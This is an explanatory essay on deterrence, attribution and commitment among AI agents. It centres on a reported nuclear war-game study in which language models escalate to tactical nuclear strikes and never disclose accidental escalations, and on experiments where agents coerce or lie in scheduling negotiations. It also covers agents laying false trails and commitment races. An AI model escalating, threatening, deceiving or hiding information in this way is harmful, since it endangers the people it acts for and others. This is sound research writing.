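The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, beginning with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration and ending with an attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave the models a description of each step but not the numbers used for scoring.

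The side that took the higher step generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. The only exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a different result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

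Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that gave the rival a chance to respond, and the rival de-escalated after 25% of them. The rate was lower for actual strikes, though Payne gives it as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated after 27% of them.

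No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. When a model de-escalated, it used less force but didn't offer the other side anything.

The 25% figure is weaker evidence against deterrence than it may seem. Threats that work can prevent a crisis, but these models started in one. To tell whether the nuclear actions made any difference, one would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated after conventional ones.

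The simulation gives more direct evidence of misperception. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider disclosing them to their rivals, but none did. Rivals mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias".

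Recognising the danger of escalation didn't reliably prevent it. In one game, Claude described a security dilemma in which each side mistook the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, then ordered several nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show rivals that pressure worked.

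### How restraint invited attack

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in the games without deadlines, and it lost all of those it played against other models. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

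GPT-5.2 began those games with 57% of the two sides' nuclear strength, but its opponents learned that it was unlikely to use its nuclear weapons. They rated its resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, more often than for either of the other models, but it was its restraint that they found credible. In the earlier arithmetic, an opponent who puts the chance of retaliation at 10% expects to gain 10 and lose 4 by attacking. An attacker can be more confident in that low estimate when the defender reliably holds back.

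At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear signalling turns into nuclear threats, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to act on them. Opponents' written assessments mentioned this, but opponents de-escalated at similar rates, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The difference in reputation therefore had little visible effect on their immediate responses.

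GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline, compared with one of the table's four games without a deadline. In a 15-turn race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a tactical nuclear strike on Claude's forces and won.

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint then helped it, because opponents didn't expect it to escalate. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 responded by threatening Claude's cities, and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces just before GPT-5.2 ordered a series of nuclear strikes.

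A player who is losing at the deadline is in much the same position as an attacker who expects punishment either way. Holding back means certain defeat, so carrying out the threat can't leave the player much worse off. A rival's past restraint therefore tells a defender little about what the rival will do once it has nothing to gain by waiting.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward a model for answers they consider helpful and harmless. On this view, the training created a high threshold for escalation but didn't forbid it. Even under a deadline, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets. But Payne acknowledges nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause.

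### How much came from the game itself

The prompts gave the models strong reasons not to back down. In one scenario, appearing weak would cause a model's allies to defect. In another, the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike, the side that struck first would probably survive, and failing to act first meant "certain destruction". This removes any assurance that restraint will be rewarded, which may be much of the reason no model made a concession.

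Payne answers that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. So the models' own tendencies mattered, but this doesn't show how any of them would have behaved with a less alarming prompt.

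The scoring also favoured escalation. The model that chose the higher step gained territory, so a threat could benefit it even if its opponent ignored the threat. GPT-5.2's win in the standoff therefore doesn't show that Claude gave in. A threat against cities counted for much less unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, so a tactical strike made later threats more valuable. These rules make a high rate of tactical nuclear use less surprising.

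The accidents could only make an action more aggressive, as *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident turned a less aggressive choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. The post also notes that Payne's charts of the models' behaviour include the accidental escalations.

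*Age of LLM* (2026), a paper on another strategy game for language models, withdrew an earlier claim about a "failure of deterrence" because of a similar problem. The claim was based on the absence of any mutual destruction, which turned out to come mainly from the game's rules.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report an experiment that suggests goals matter. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let each side set its own agenda. The two sides avoided war, even when one received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move instead of picking from a list, so the experiment can't show which difference from Payne's design mattered. They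 suggest running one model a few hundred times in a single scenario, varying only the players' goals and whether they pick moves from a list.

If the finding about goals is right, it matters for ordinary software agents too, since owners nearly always give their agents an objective. An agent told to win a dispute may act more aggressively than one told to manage it.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the training data instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy is much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also have a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons in public than they are in private, because deterrence depends on it. A model that learns from public statements may take that posture at face value. Panda and Reddie add that games between language models are evidence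 about the models, not about human leaders. This seriously limits their use for studying a possible war between states, but matters less for studying how AI agents treat threats.

Twenty-one games are also too few to support some of Payne's conclusions. He argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, based partly on one game in which two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 that also trusted each other's signals played peacefully for 40 turns.

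The evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal is stronger. If deadlines made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between one of four games and eight of eight would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes, including threats to the regime's survival, and Payne can't fully separate the two. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds when he told it that survival required striking first but did not enforce a deadline, which suggests the deadline itself had some effect.

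### Later tests with other models

AI companies have since replaced all three models, so the results may not describe the agents that people use now. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 again and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used a different test from Payne's game, asking each model to advise a real country in 76 crises by choosing one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

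All eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers, and Claude never did. But they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. On average, the models recommended using or threatening to use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

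Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. When the option was a large strategic strike, GPT-5.2 chose threats or strikes 4.2 percentage points more often with these sentences added. This change is small compared with the model's reversal in Payne's games, but the two results don't contradict each other, because in Jensen's test the model had no score to protect, no opponent and no earlier turns to learn from.

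The models' advice was often inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. This matters for credibility because a rival that tested an agent once and saw it hold back would learn little about what it would do the next time.

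Leo Keay, who uses AI to simulate possible wars between the United States, China and Russia, describes a more moderate pattern in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran the scenarios hundreds of times. The model usually turned to nuclear weapons when a conventional defeat in the region looked imminent, and its strikes were usually limited. Most of the conflicts ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 also escalated when defeat was close, but Keay considers Payne's abstract scenarios a poor guide to how a real war would escalate.

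### Threats between scheduling agents

Far more owners will probably let an agent arrange their meetings than let one control nuclear weapons. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate a time for their users to meet. They told one agent to get its user's preferred slot and, in some runs, to use coercion. That agent had tools that could penalize the other, which saw the consequences through system alerts.

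The coercive agent won the preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when the researchers told it to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting scheduled. In many of these failures the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the other agent refused. The researchers allowed the coercive negotiations only 8 turns instead of the usual 12, which may have raised the failure rate somewhat.

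Coercion gained the coercing agent's user little. Smith and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a bad slot or no deal. An agent that always accepted a reasonable compromise would average 0.5. The coercive agents averaged about 0.54, with nearly all their runs ending in either the preferred slot or no meeting. An agent that insists on its preferred slot has to get it half the time to match one that compromises, and when it fails, the other user loses the meeting too.

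Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the opponent. Coercion significantly raised the score in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and lowered it in 7. An agent that doesn't know which model it faces therefore can't know whether a threat will help its user. Lying worked better than coercion. Agents that lied won the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended in no deal.

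The experiment measures what happens when someone tells an agent to coerce, so it can't show how often agents would make threats on their own. It also doesn't isolate the effect of threats, because agents could argue for their preferred slot, and the Claude models hardly ever made a threat even when instructed to. When they did, they threatened a negative review or report. The agents arranged only one meeting. If they had to deal with each other every week, an agent that won the first slot with a threat might lose later ones for its user, or the target might learn that giving in only brings more threats.

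## Deterrence when there are many possible attackers

In the scheduling experiment, each agent knew which agent was threatening it. On a server that dozens of agents use, an owner whose jobs disappear may not know whose agent deleted them. Punishing an owner requires attribution, which means establishing which agent carried out an action and who owns that agent. If a defender can identify the agent after half of all attacks, and can find its owner in 40% of those cases, the defender can retaliate against the owner after only 20% of attacks.

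Retaliation at that rate would not deter the attacker in the earlier example, which would gain 10 from an attack and lose 40 from retaliation. More resolve won't help, because the defender already retaliates whenever it knows whom to punish. The defender could deter the attacker by raising the penalty above 50, but a harsher penalty does more harm when it falls on the wrong party.

### How one aggressor shelters the others

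Poor attribution mainly lowers the expected penalty when there is one suspect, but when there are several it also links their behaviour, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky showed in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, one of several parties may get an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may fail to reveal an attack, suggest one that never happened or point to the wrong party. The defender benefits from punishing the culprit but loses by punishing someone innocent, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough. Each party attacks if its gain exceeds the additional punishment it expects from attacking.

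Suppose A and B are the only suspects, and the defender retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Evidence pointing to B turns up after 80% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. If the two attack equally often, this evidence makes B 80% likely to be guilty, and the defender retaliates. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the same evidence makes B only 50% likely to be guilty, because A's attacks now produce it as often as B's do. B can then attack without facing retaliation, although neither B nor the quality of the evidence has changed.

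B then attacks more, which makes A look less guilty. But suspicion depends on how active each party is compared with the others, so if both doubled their attacks, each would be about as suspect as before. This is why the model has only one equilibrium. Many models of crime waves have several equilibria, so the same group can settle at a high or a low level of crime.

A defender that concentrates on its worst enemies may end up facing more attacks. Baliga and colleagues criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018 for focusing on China and Russia. They argue that neglecting other attackers emboldens them, and that their attacks then make it harder to tell when China or Russia is responsible. They recommend aiming threats at the attackers that are easiest to deter, such as those whose attacks are easy to recognise.

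Some attackers deliberately cause confusion about who is responsible. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it already had a reputation for such attacks. Cases like this fit the model but don't test it, since nobody can observe how often Russia would have attacked if North Korea had lacked that reputation.

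Defenders also blame the wrong attacker on their own. In 1998, the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

Software agents can lay false trails too, as some did in Anthropic's backend experiment. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it is unclear whether AI will make attribution easier or harder. AI can sift through a lot of evidence, but many attackers may use similar tools or imitate one another's style. A defender that captures an attacking agent could test how it responds to threats, which is hardly possible with a human attacker. These tests lose their value if the owner can update the agent.

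### When better evidence weakens deterrence

More information about attacks can lead to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which Israel gets a chance to attack Iran, Saudi Arabia does, or neither does, and all three cases are equally likely. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. Of the attacks it detects, all the Israeli ones look Israeli, while half the Saudi ones look Saudi and half look Israeli. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, so Iran retaliates.

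Now suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. If nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looks Saudi would be only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, an attack that looks Israeli is now only 62% likely to be Israeli, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never responds.

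Greater certainty can also backfire with a single suspect. In another example, the United States detects three-quarters of North Korean attacks but also has a false alarm a quarter of the time when there is no attack. It retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure there was an attack, and North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of what it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which appears in a third of the attacks they detect. North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%, because an apparent attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm and the United States retaliates against it less often.

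These effects depend on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect. An improvement kept secret from them could only help. Some improvements always strengthen deterrence even when attackers know about them, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose source is clear. On a shared server, a log that reliably shows which agent's credentials cancelled a job should therefore be more useful than an alarm that reports only the cancellation.

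### Leaving punishment to others

Even when everyone knows who attacked, each party may prefer that someone else retaliate. In an earlier example, a defender lost 15 by retaliating but prevented two later attacks that would each have caused a loss of 10. Suppose instead that five owners share a server and each is equally likely to suffer those later attacks. Retaliation still saves the group 20, but the owner who retaliates loses 15 and saves only 4 on average, so no owner retaliates.

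Reducing the loss from retaliating only partly solves the problem. If an owner loses 3 by retaliating and punishing the attacker saves each owner 4, each would rather retaliate than let the attacker escape, but would prefer that another owner do it. Suppose the five owners decide independently and one punisher is enough. In the equilibrium where all five are equally likely to act, each is indifferent between acting and waiting. This requires a 3/4 chance that the other four all hold back, so that acting saves an expected 4 × 3/4 = 3. The chance that all five hold back and the attacker escapes is then about 70%. With only two owners, who would each save 10, that chance would be 9%.

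A community can avoid this problem if punishing is in each member's own interest. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a group can sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. In each round, members play a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. Everyone cooperates at first, but a member whose partner defects then defects against everybody. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so members lose nothing immediately by punishing. Defection spreads from partner to partner and eventually lowers the first defector's payoff too. If members care enough about the future, nobody wants to defect first.

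In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this research, Wolitzky (2022) explains that the number of defectors grows exponentially at first. Defection therefore takes only about twice as long to spread through a million agents as through a thousand, so the threat of spreading defection can deter even in a large group if its members are patient.

However, this punishment destroys cooperation even among members who did nothing wrong. A patient agent that has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection, which makes the threat less credible. One solution is to make the punishment milder, for example by restarting cooperation from time to time. Camera (2024) found that a community sanction that operates in cycles deters cheating less effectively than permanent punishment but gives members more reason to punish.

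Wolitzky reports that if each agent has a small chance of being one that always defects, anonymous cooperation collapses in a large enough group, however patient the other agents are. If that chance is one in 1,000, a group of 10,000 will contain about ten such agents. They will set off the spread of defection anyway, so the other agents lose little by defecting too. Any large population of software agents will probably include some with bugs or hostile owners, so it can't rely on the spread of defection as a punishment.

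The group then has to punish individuals, so it needs names and records. Kandori found that cooperation is possible in many more situations when members carry labels such as a reputation or a licence. But somebody still has to report the cheat. When buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, a buyer who left a bad rating risked receiving one in return. Research that Wolitzky cites found that sellers in 2006 and 2007 often rated buyers shortly after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings, probably to stop this retaliation.

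### Agents that return under new names

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent can't easily get a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied communities whose members can discard one identity and return with another. A cheat there can never end up worse off than a newcomer, so a bad reputation has no effect if members treat newcomers as well as they treat one another.

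Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, and a newcomer loses 3 in each of its first four dealings. A cheater that returns under a new name then loses 12, more than it gained. But honest newcomers also lose 12. Wolitzky adds that if agents sometimes defect by accident, the availability of new names limits how well the community can do, no matter how patient its members are.

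New names are especially easy to create in software, because an owner can start a thousand agents with no more effort than one. A refundable deposit of 12 for each name would deter the same cheating and wouldn't penalise honest newcomers, as long as they could afford it and trusted whoever held the money. Another solution is an identifier that links every agent to its owner, so that replacing the agent doesn't erase the record.

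### A duel with three sides

A third party can also change whom it makes sense to attack. In a well-known puzzle, three duellists take turns shooting until only one is alive. A hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, and C never misses. A shoots first, then B, then C.

A does best by missing on purpose. If A kills B, C shoots next and will certainly kill A. If A kills C, B shoots next, and A survives only one time in seven. But if A misses, B shoots at C, because C would otherwise kill B. If B hits, A gets the first shot in a duel with B, which gives A a 3/7 chance. If B misses, C kills B, and A has one shot at C. A's chance of survival is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%. Aiming at C would lower it to 31%, and aiming at B to 26%.

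B survives 38% of the time and C only 22%, although C is the best shot. C's perfect aim would help it frighten off a single opponent, but when there are two, it gives B a reason to shoot at C first. A benefits from B's presence, since A would survive a duel with C only a third of the time, even if A shot first.

The order of shooting matters a great deal. If C could shoot first, it would kill B and then survive A's one shot two times in three. A strong party that expects to become everyone's target may therefore want to strike early. The puzzle exaggerates the danger because nobody in it can stop shooting. If all three could trust one another to put down their guns, they would all survive.

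Unlike a duellist, an agent may not know how many opponents it has. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks when an agent should attack a rival it has found if there may be others it hasn't noticed. A hidden agent might attack whoever strikes first or help those who hold back. In one of Dam's examples, the rival is certain to keep attacking. If no other agent is involved, striking it first raises the agent's expected survival from 1.91 to 2.63 rounds out of three.

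Dam proves that this advantage is secure only if the agent puts the chance of a hidden party getting involved at 44.5% or less. Above that, some beliefs about what the hidden party would do make striking the worse choice. With 200 further rounds instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%. For any course of action, the limit is below 50% unless the agent knows that every alternative would destroy it. These limits are for the worst case, so an agent with good evidence about how hidden parties behave may still have reason to strike when the chance of their involvement is higher.

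### Why alliances keep shifting

Weaker parties can form alliances for protection, but alliances also make attacks easier. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2015) models countries that can attack together if they are allies or share an ally. The target can call on any of its allies that aren't attacking it.

Jackson and Nei consider a network of alliances stable if no country is open to a successful attack, no two countries could make such an attack possible by forming a new alliance, and every existing alliance is necessary to keep its members safe. They include the last condition because maintaining an alliance takes resources.

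An example with three equally strong countries shows why these conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the larger force always wins. If there are no alliances, any two countries can form one and defeat the third. If all three are allies, any two can still turn on the third, whose only allies are now its attackers. If there are one or two alliances, at least one country can still be defeated by the other two.

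In a larger group, a country could protect itself with more alliances, but it will drop those it doesn't currently need. That leaves it too few defenders if some of its allies combine against it. Jackson and Nei prove that no network of alliances meets all three conditions, whatever the countries' relative strengths. Peace is possible if defence is so strong that no two countries could defeat a third, but then no country needs an ally.

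Trade changes this result in two ways. It gives countries a reason to keep alliances that they don't need for defence, so a target has more defenders. It also makes an attack on a trading partner more expensive. With enough trade, many peaceful networks become stable.

The historical record is consistent with this. Countries had an average of 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from 70% to 95%. Wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960, while trade expanded. Jackson and Nei also find that countries that trade heavily with their allies are less likely to be at war with anyone.

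But nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy may also have contributed to the decline in wars, and their effects are hard to separate from those of trade. Trade per person grew by over a third in each decade from 1881 to 1913, yet the First World War followed soon after. Jackson and Nei argue that trade was not yet extensive enough to prevent that war.

If the model carries over to software, agents whose owners regularly do business should be less likely to join an attack on a partner. Agents that can form and drop alliances within seconds may have even less stable networks than nineteenth-century states did. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

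### Retaliation by vote

Allies that own a weapon jointly also have to agree on when to use it. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a coalition that decides by vote. If retaliation takes only a few votes, attackers will expect a response, but a mistake by one or two members can start a war. Requiring more votes reduces that risk but also weakens the threat.

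In one of Aambø's cases, each of four members votes to retaliate after 75% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. If they judge independently, the voting rules give these results:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after an attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.6% | 34.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 94.9% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% |

Aambø favours the rule with the widest gap between the two rates, which is usually two votes out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although it takes only half the votes. Averaged over 13 sets of assumptions about the members' judgement, this rule led to retaliation after 92% of attacks and 12% of false alarms. Giving one member sole control did worst overall, because nobody else could correct that member's errors.

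Deterrence depends on this gap, but the widest gap isn't always best. If an attacker gains 10 from attacking and loses 40 from retaliation, any gap above 25 percentage points is enough to deter it. In the table, even unanimity meets this threshold, and it almost never leads to mistaken retaliation. For weapons that could destroy a country, avoiding a 5% chance of error may be worth more than strengthening a threat that is already sufficient.

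However, requiring a unanimous vote makes deterrence fragile. If each member's chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack falls from 75% to 70%, the chance that all four do so falls to 24%, and deterrence fails. Requiring only three votes keeps the threat credible but leads to a few more mistaken retaliations.

The results depend on members judging independently, which Aambø acknowledges is unrealistic. If all four relied on the same faulty sensor, they would tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were always identical, they would retaliate after 75% of attacks and 10% of false alarms under every voting rule, just like a single member. Four agents running the same model could easily have this problem. The analysis also assumes that members vote honestly, but a member that would suffer most from a wider war might vote no and hope that the others provide enough votes to retaliate.

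### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligent AI, a policy they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that pushed ahead would expect its rivals to disrupt the project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), rivals could use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort.

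The threat to wreck a state's project combines punishment with denial, because the state gains nothing from a project that rivals have wrecked. Suppose a project costs 4 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. If rivals would wreck it 70% of the time, it is worth only 3 on average, which is less than it costs, so the state does better not to start.

When several rivals could sabotage a dangerous project, each may wait for another to act, because all of them would benefit but the saboteur would bear most of the risk of retaliation. A state whose project fails may also suspect the wrong rival, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

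Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves further study but worry about escalation. As AI improves the security of data centres, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. If a state wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system at a particular site, it might attack that site and risk nuclear war. Deterrence also requires the main parties to understand it in the same way, because a government that doesn't expect anyone to sabotage its project has no reason to hold back.

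They also expect any such arrangement to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let states build advanced systems without huge data centres, leaving rivals less to watch or attack. The delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, but states might also use it to train AI systems to act against their rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power.

A more basic objection is that the first state to succeed may face no retaliation. If its AI can disable its rivals' weapons, their threats matter only before the project is finished. A state that thinks it has an 80% chance of finishing in secret puts the chance of retaliation at 20%. That was too low to deter the attacker on the shared server, and the state would gain far more than 10 from dominating every rival. The shared danger of an AI disaster may not stop it either, as Tan (2026) concludes from another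 race model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would be so secure. Rivals could steal its model, and very rapid progress would make it more likely that no state could control the result. They don't conclude whether MAIM or an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of nuclear war.

Deterrence depends largely on whether rivals would act in time, despite incomplete evidence and some risk to themselves. A state could make its threat more believable by binding itself to attack any project that crosses a fixed limit, but it would then have to attack even when its intelligence was wrong.

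## Binding commitments and how they can cause or limit a fight

A state that binds itself to attack any AI project that exceeds a fixed limit gives up the option of holding back, so rivals might believe its threat. Game theorists call a binding restriction on one's own future choices that others can observe a commitment. In the game of chicken, driver A could make one by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. With the payoffs used earlier, driver B would then get 0 by yielding or −4 by holding firm, so B yields and A gets 4. If both drivers had kept their wheels and randomised between yielding and holding firm, A could have expected only 4/3.

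This fails if B has thrown out its own wheel before seeing what A did. Suppose A expects B to commit soon if it hasn't already. If A waits, it will have to yield and get 0. If A commits now, it gets 4 if B can still steer and −4 if B can't, so committing is better as long as A thinks B can probably still steer. B can reason the same way, and if both commit at once, they collide.

Binding commitments can cause a fight when two agents make them at about the same time. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and that each need some time to verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is 100 hours on a computing cluster, the two are evenly matched, and each loses 15 hours by fighting. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 hours from a fight, so either would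 accept 40 if the other had already committed to demanding 60. If one commits and the other sees this before committing, the first gets 60. But if both commit before seeing the other's choice, they fight because their demands total 120, although any split that gave each side between 35 and 65 would have been better for both.

DiGiovanni doubts that the agents can fix this just by each promising to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. If B can see that A will back down, B has good reason to demand 60 and wait, so A may prefer a demand it can't revoke.

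A delay that applies to everyone might work better. Suppose agents register their commitments on a shared system that timestamps each one and makes it binding a minute later. Until then, either agent can withdraw. Only the agent that registered later can make its decision depend on the other's. If A registers a demand for 60 and B does the same a second later, B can file the decision "withdraw unless A withdraws" and get 40 instead of 35. Both decisions stay sealed until the minute is up, so neither agent can gain by announcing early that it will stand firm.

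This still rewards the faster agent, but it makes the worst outcome less likely. It does nothing if agents can bind themselves elsewhere. B might also refuse to withdraw to build a reputation for stubbornness.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may hurry to commit before they understand the consequences. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

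Being first here depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. A rival's commitments can't sway an agent that hasn't yet learned about them, so the agent has a reason to commit before it finds out much about the rival, even though that is when it is least able to choose its commitments well.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can start a fight if two agents disagree about what bullying is. Kokotajlo's example uses two standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A can use all 100 hours on the cluster, B has work for only 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 hours for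 A and 33 for B. If A has committed to punish anyone who leaves it less than 67 hours, and B anyone who leaves it less than 50, each will think the other is the bully and they will fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI may not foresee this problem, because the pressure to commit early would make it act sooner than it otherwise should, when it may not be very wise. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but they may be more common among AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves for life just by altering their code. People can't rewrite their own minds this way. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

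The main counterargument is that a sound reasoner would refuse to reward early commitment. If B is known for holding firm against such commitments, A gets −4 by throwing out its steering wheel. This can deter commitment even if only some opponents hold firm. If a share *f* of opponents refuse to yield, an agent that commits expects 4 − 8*f*, which is less than the 4/3 from ordinary play once *f* is above one-third.

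Kokotajlo accepts much of this. An agent that asks how a threat arose before responding is neither a bully nor a coward in the argument's sense. Kokotajlo expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well, but worries that the systems people actually build may not. Developers might program a system to follow the textbook rule of making the best reply to whatever an opponent does, or the system might learn to do so early in training and make a binding commitment before it learns better.

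Refusing to yield is also a commitment, and it protects an agent only against rivals that haven't yet committed themselves. A rival already committed to a harsh demand will carry out its threat even though it gains nothing by doing so. The agent that refused to yield then avoids exploitation but ends up in a fight.

### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can also prevent conflict if they depend on what the other side commits to. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. For the two restaurant-booking assistants in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Clifton's 2020 agenda gives a program that amounts to this:

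```
if other_program == this_program:
    book one table
else:
    book everything
```

If both owners submit this program, each assistant books one table and each owner gets 3. If A's owner submits anything else, B's assistant books everything, and A's owner gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the assistants meet only once. Mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium, since an owner gains nothing by being the only one to submit the cooperative program.

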